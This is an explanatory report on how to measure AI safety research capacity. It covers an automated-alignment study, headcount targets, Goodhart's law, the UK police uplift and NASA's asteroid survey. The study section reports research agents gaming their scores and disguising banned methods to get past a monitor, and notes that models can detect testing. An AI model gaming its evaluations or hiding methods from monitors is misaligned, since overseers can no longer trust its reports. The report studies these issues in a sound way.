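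|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
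| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how its work is scored |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. After a monitoring system approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one advanced chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

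The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

If training raises a model's score from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect, it closes 0.45 / 0.60 = 75% of the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, though this check could miss drops of up to about 13 points.

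Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### The comparison with human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

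Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct comparison. The humans couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is.

The size of the agents' lead over human researchers on deception depends heavily on which results are compared. Anthropic says that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. But the 85% is an average over several agent runs, each a long search, while the 20% is an average over single human attempts. When Anthropic compares the best agent result with the best human result, it puts Claude's lead at only 20%.

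The clearest advantage is cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 and produced and tested about 150 ideas, while one human idea that took eight hours cost $1,200. The $960 leaves out the chips used for training and the time people spent setting up the experiment.

### What this means for output per person

The study doesn't show that one researcher can now do the work of 150. People still had to choose the failures and check the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark they considered. If agents speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of

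1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

For agents that work ten times as fast as people, this gives:

| Share of the work that agents do | Output per researcher |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times |

At 50%, the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's count would do as much as about 1,100 people without agents. Nobody has measured the real share across the field, and it surely varies a lot between kinds of work. Even a modest share would make counts from 2022 and 2026 hard to compare, since the same number of people could do considerably more in 2026.

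The results may also not apply to harder research. Every failure in the study had benchmarks that could show whether a method worked. Failures that are new, very rare or too subtle for people to recognise have no such benchmarks, so the agents would have no score to improve. The main experiments used small models and short training runs, and did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better than the study's 28 participants.

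In a further test that was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests the approach can work on large models too, but the score again came from an automated audit of the same ten failures.

Someone also has to check the agents for cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most cases looked harmless, with the agent repeating the same experiment to get a better score by luck, but some agents tried to disguise a banned method. None of the 39 attempts produced a reported result. However, the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and more capable ones might succeed.

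AI tools may increase the value of experience. In the late-2025 interviews, employers said that senior engineers used these tools far more effectively than juniors did, because the seniors noticed badly designed code that juniors accepted. If that is typical, the team with six senior researchers would gain more from the same tools than the team with two, and its lead would grow even though both teams still had 30 people.

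### Can the UK and US cases separate these effects?

The UK institute has more staff than the US centre, but in the first half of 2026 it also had more money, steadier leadership and more political support. Any of these could explain why its work was more visible. Comparing only these two institutes can't show how much of the UK institute's success comes from staff numbers, because the other differences favour it too.

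Changes within each body are more informative. The UK institute lost early access to Mythos 5.1 without any known cut in staff, and the US centre stopped publishing most of its assessments because of an order, not a shortage of testers. These cases show that losing access or permission can by itself reduce an institute's output, but not how much adding staff would increase it.

The UK institute grew from 14 researchers in late 2023 to over 100 technical staff in 2026, but it is hard to tell how much the added staff increased its capacity. It also gained computing power, experience and contacts at AI companies during those years, and the models it tested became far more capable. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a 2024 test of the same model by the UK and US institutes, but they did the work jointly, so the results can't be used to compare what each could do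 with its own staff.

The best test would be a large increase in the US centre's staff while its powers stayed the same. The House bill would come fairly close. It would authorise $20 million a year without requiring anyone to act on the centre's findings, though it would also give the centre a more secure legal basis. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this money the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

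## Setting a headcount target, and what could replace it

Nobody gains much by inflating McAleese's count, because a company that reclassified ten engineers as safety researchers would only get a slightly higher figure in a forum post. But if a government or funder paid for each extra researcher, organisations would have a reason to reclassify staff, and the count would become less accurate just as people began to rely on it.

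### Goodhart and Campbell

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks set targets for growth in the money supply because it had helped to predict the economy's behavior. Its links to the economy then broke down, most severely for the measures of money the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later wrote in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he had meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line".

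Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the kind of relationship Goodhart described between two things can be real but depends on the institutions that existed when people collected the data. More safety researchers probably do mean more safety research today, because most organisations hire when they have a project, some money and a supervisor. An organisation that earned a bonus for each recruit might hire without any of these.

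Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued more broadly in the same decade that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, contractors who earned more when test scores rose taught pupils the answers. Some American police departments, under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, gave burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. A researcher who studied the practice believed that some of the confessions were false.

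Campbell also pointed out that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although officials guarded the votes far more carefully. This was because votes decided who got jobs and money, while politicians had hardly used the census. McAleese's count, like that census, has hardly been used to make such decisions.

### Reaching 2,000 researchers on paper

Suppose a government wanted the world to have 2,000 technical safety researchers. Starting from McAleese's 604, it could get there in two steps:

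| Step | Researchers added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 2025 count | – | 604 |
| Reclassify the teams that refine commercial models after their initial training | 500 | 1,104 |
| Hire recent graduates of fellowships | 896 | 2,000 |

The 500 people are Arb Research's rough minimum for "iterative alignment", and they would keep doing the same work. The graduates would be new, and there are enough of them, since fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 in 2026. But if each senior researcher can supervise four juniors, 896 juniors need 224 senior researchers, who are already in short supply.

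*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes cases where people manipulate a metric from cases where raising it doesn't produce the desired result. An organisation could manipulate a headcount target by relabelling existing staff as safety staff. It could also hire junior researchers in good faith but add little research because nobody can supervise them.

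A target that counted people instead of FTEs would be even easier to meet. The government could count everyone who attended a fellowship that year and reach 2,000 without creating any jobs. A stricter definition would help, such as a year of full-time employment researching topics on a published list. A funder could enforce that for the staff it pays for, but it would have to rely on a company's own account of how its engineers divide their time.

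### Targets proposed for AI safety

No government or major funder appears to have set a target for the number of safety researchers worldwide. McAleese came closest when he suggested that a few thousand FTEs might be the minimum, based on the size of other large scientific projects.

Governments have set headcount targets for their institutes, such as Hogarth's 50–60 technical researchers by the end of 2024 and Japan's 100 staff by fiscal 2028. Japan's prime minister had first asked for 200 to match the UK, but matching another country is a weak reason for choosing a target.

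Other proposals concern the share of resources that goes to safety. In October 2023 a group of researchers including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, an amount comparable to their spending on making AI more capable. By Glass.ai's generous count, 3.4% of staff at four leading companies were in safety roles. If safety's share of spending is similar, it would have to rise about tenfold to reach a third. Much of that increase, too, could come from relabelling.

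In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team over four years. Computing power is easier to measure than safety staff, but outsiders had no way to check who was using it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

### 20,000 police officers

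Between 2019 and 2023, the British government pursued a target of 20,000 additional police officers in England and Wales. Forces had lost more than 21,000 officers during spending cuts after 2009–10. The target was harder to manipulate than one for AI safety would be, because police officers have legal powers that police clerks do not.

Together, police forces met the target. By March 2023 they had 20,951 additional officers, according to *Police recruitment target hit now to secure the benefits*, a follow-up by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. They had to recruit 46,505 people, or 2.2 for each additional officer, because so many others left. *Performance Tracker 2025*, a review of public services by the Institute for Government think tank, found that every force except London's Metropolitan Police hit its own target.

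The Home Office, the department responsible for policing, estimated that about a quarter of first-year recruits had already worked for the police as community support officers, volunteers or civilian staff, according to the National Audit Office's *The Police Uplift Programme* (2022). Unless forces refilled the old posts, these moves increased the number of officers but not the total number of people working for the police.

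The count also rose by far the fastest in the final three months before the deadline, by about 4,000 officers, according to the BBC's *How did the government meet its police pledge?* The Institute for Government's *Hitting the 20,000 police officer target won't fix the criminal justice sector's problems* gives 5,771 for the same quarter, which may be the number recruited before subtracting those who left. It also repeats a journalist's suggestion that forces had encouraged failed candidates to reapply and retiring officers to stay until after the deadline.

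#### Experience and attrition

Rapid recruitment left the police with far less experience. The National Audit Office expected 38% of officers to have served for under five years by 2023–24, up from 12% in 2014–15. Half of the 40 chief constables who answered its survey said coaching a recruit could take up to about 50% of an experienced officer's time. Most recruits spent more than half their first year learning. The Institute for Government reports that some recruits had mentors who had only just finished their own two-year probation.

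In 2023–24, 16% of new officers left within a year, compared with 3–4% a year among officers with four to 25 years' service. The leaving rate among the programme's recruits has since fallen. But 4,877 officers resigned in the year to March 2026, the second-highest number on record, according to LBC's *Number of police officers sacked hits record high, figures show*.

The loss of experience probably mattered. *Identifying factors associated with changes in charge volumes* (Cole, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), a Home Office study, compared police forces over about twelve years to see what predicted the number of criminal charges for eight offences with identifiable victims, such as burglary and assault. Forces with more experienced officers brought more charges for all eight offences, while forces with more officers did so for only four. These associations can't prove that experience caused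 the charges, but they suggest that a surge of recruits can lower a workforce's output per person for several years.

#### What the programme achieved

Its supporters pointed to what the public would see. In *Number of police officers protecting our streets at record high*, an April 2023 announcement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said thousands of the officers were already tackling crime. Home Secretary Suella Braverman added that the recruits were more representative of the communities they served. The audit partly supports her claim, since 42% of new recruits by December 2021 were women, which had raised women's share of all officers from 32% to 34%.

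The auditors also thought the Home Office had run the programme well, partly because its aims were narrow. The programme also improved the workforce data by giving the 43 forces, which had collected figures in different ways, a common format. The AI safety field still lacks one.

It is much less clear whether the programme reduced crime. The Home Office predicted that the new officers would help prevent about 505,000 crimes a year, but it admitted that its evidence was weak and had no plan to measure the effect. Crest Advisory's *Making the Neighbourhood Policing Guarantee Work*, based on interviews with officers and an analysis of police data, found that the programme had not yet led to better outcomes. The programme did restore the total number of officers, which was 3% higher in March 2024 than in March 2010, but there were 7% fewer officers per head of population.

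#### Keeping the number up

The worst side effects came after forces had met the target. In 2025–26 the government offered £270 million to forces that kept their officer numbers up. Forces that were short of money therefore cut spending on civilian staff and put more officers into civilian jobs, according to the National Audit Office's *Police productivity* (2025). The police inspectorate had said in 2024 that the focus on officer numbers was "hindering efficiency and effectiveness, not helping it".

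In January 2026 the government dropped the target. In *Final Police Funding Settlement (England and Wales) 2026-27*, a statement to Parliament, the policing minister said the grant had in some cases encouraged forces to put more officers in back offices (Jones, 2026). An AI institute with a similar grant would probably cut operations staff, software engineers and computing before researchers.

The government replaced the target with another headcount target of 13,000 more people in neighbourhood policing by 2029. Full Fact's *Has the government delivered 13,000 additional neighbourhood police?* (2026) notes that this figure includes trainees and people moved from other roles. In the year to March 2026, neighbourhood teams grew by 3,814, while the total number of officers fell by 566. The teams also include community support officers, but much of the growth must have come from reassigning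 existing staff.

### Finding asteroids

NASA set a different kind of target in 1998, when it committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide within ten years. Asteroids that size could cause a global disaster. The target measured the share of these dangerous asteroids that had been found, so hiring more astronomers would count only if they found more of them.

To measure progress, astronomers needed to know how many such asteroids existed, including those nobody had seen. Repeat sightings give one way to estimate this. If astronomers already know of *M* asteroids, and a new survey sees *n*, of which *m* are already known, then the total is roughly

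N = M × n / m.

Suppose astronomers know of 800 asteroids, and a new survey detects 100, of which 90 are already in the catalogue. The estimated total is then about 889, of which they have found 90%. The method assumes that the new survey is equally likely to detect known and unknown asteroids. Dark asteroids break this assumption because ordinary telescopes tend to miss them every time. An infrared telescope is less likely to miss them because it detects their heat.

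In 2011, about three years after the deadline, NASA announced that it had passed the goal, based on results from an infrared space telescope. It estimated that there were 981 large near-Earth asteroids, of which astronomers had found 911, or 93%. Estimates in the early 1990s had put the total at about 2,000, which would have made 911 less than half.

AI safety has no agreed total to measure against. Researchers disagree about which behaviours are dangerous, and each new model may have flaws the last one didn't. A flaw that a company fixes in one model can also return in the next, whereas an asteroid stays in the catalogue. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

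The repeat-sighting method could still be used to estimate how many flaws a single model has. Suppose two institutes test the model separately and find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common. The formula gives a total of 30, of which they have found 25. But if they test in similar ways, they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so the estimate will be too low. The UK institute and the US centre often work together, which makes their results even less suitable for this method.

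### Measures for an institute

Without a total, an institute can at least report on its own work. Five figures would say more about its capacity than headcount alone:

| Measure | Data available now | How to game it | What headcount adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at each level of seniority | UK pay bands, but not the number of people in each | Promote people without changing their jobs | Whether the whole team is big enough |
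| Share of major models tested before release | Company system cards and institute announcements; no agreed list of models | Leave difficult models off the list, or count a token test | Whether a low share could be due to a lack of staff |
| Time from access to result | Some release and publication dates; few access dates | Start the clock late, or run fewer tests | Whether speed comes from efficiency or from more people |
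| Share of findings published | Published reports, but no total for unpublished findings | Split one finding into several, or publish only the harmless ones | A hint of how much work the public can't see |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | A few examples in system cards and official statements | Report only flaws that are easy to fix | Whether anyone is free to test the fixes |

Seniority is the easiest figure to produce, because any employer has the records. It should include years of relevant experience as well as job titles, since an institute can quickly change a title. Hogarth's total for the team's experience was a start, but it didn't show whether the team had a few veterans or many people with two years each.

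To measure the share of models tested, someone outside the institute should list the models that count before the year begins, using a rule such as each leading company's most capable new model. The institute should then give a reason for each model it didn't test. If it tested six of eight models, lacked staff for one and couldn't get access to the other, its score would be 75%, and hiring could raise it only to 88%. Anthropic's refusal to provide Mythos 5.1 would count as a gap in the UK institute's coverage, attributed to access rather than staffing.

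A measure of speed should count from the day testers get a working model. The UK institute published its Mythos findings six days after the announcement, but it may have had the model for weeks.

An institute should withhold some findings. For example, it should share a method for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot only with the company and officials. It could still publish the number of findings it had withheld. With such a record, the public could have seen how much it lost when the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments in June 2026.

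The number of flaws fixed is the measure closest to an actual improvement in safety, but it depends on the company as well as the institute. Similarly, MPs warned in the Public Accounts Committee's *The Police Uplift Programme* that the extra police officers would add to the pressure on courts that already had a huge backlog. If a company had too few engineers to fix the flaws testers found, sending it twice as many would only add to its backlog. The institute should also retest each fix with new examples, because a company can block one harmful prompt and leave the underlying weakness in place.

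A low count of flaws can be a good sign, because the institute would have fewer to find if a company fixed more of them before handing over its model. Similarly, American studies generally link extra police officers to fewer arrests, perhaps because the officers deter crime, as Cole and colleagues note.

### The risk of shallow tests

Critics could object that output measures reward quick, shallow work. In the UK institute's research on token budgets, low token limits made the best models look far less capable at cyber tasks. An institute that set low limits would spend far less per test, cover more models and report sooner. It would do better on two of the five measures while badly underestimating what the models could do.

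This would be harder to hide if the institute published how many tokens it allowed in each test, how many attempts it ran and how many transcripts its staff read. It could also set a minimum depth that a test must meet to count. Outsiders could repeat a sample of the tests. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers.

Using several measures together should also help, because cutting corners to improve one will often worsen another. Campbell thought so too, though he acknowledged that not everyone agreed. The surest protection is to base the institute's budget on the cost of its tasks rather than on any of the scores.

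Replacing headcount with better measures will take time. In 2025 the Home Office still had no agreed definition of police productivity, ten years after the National Audit Office reported that the department lacked good data on it. An institute that waits for perfect measures could easily report only headcount for a decade.
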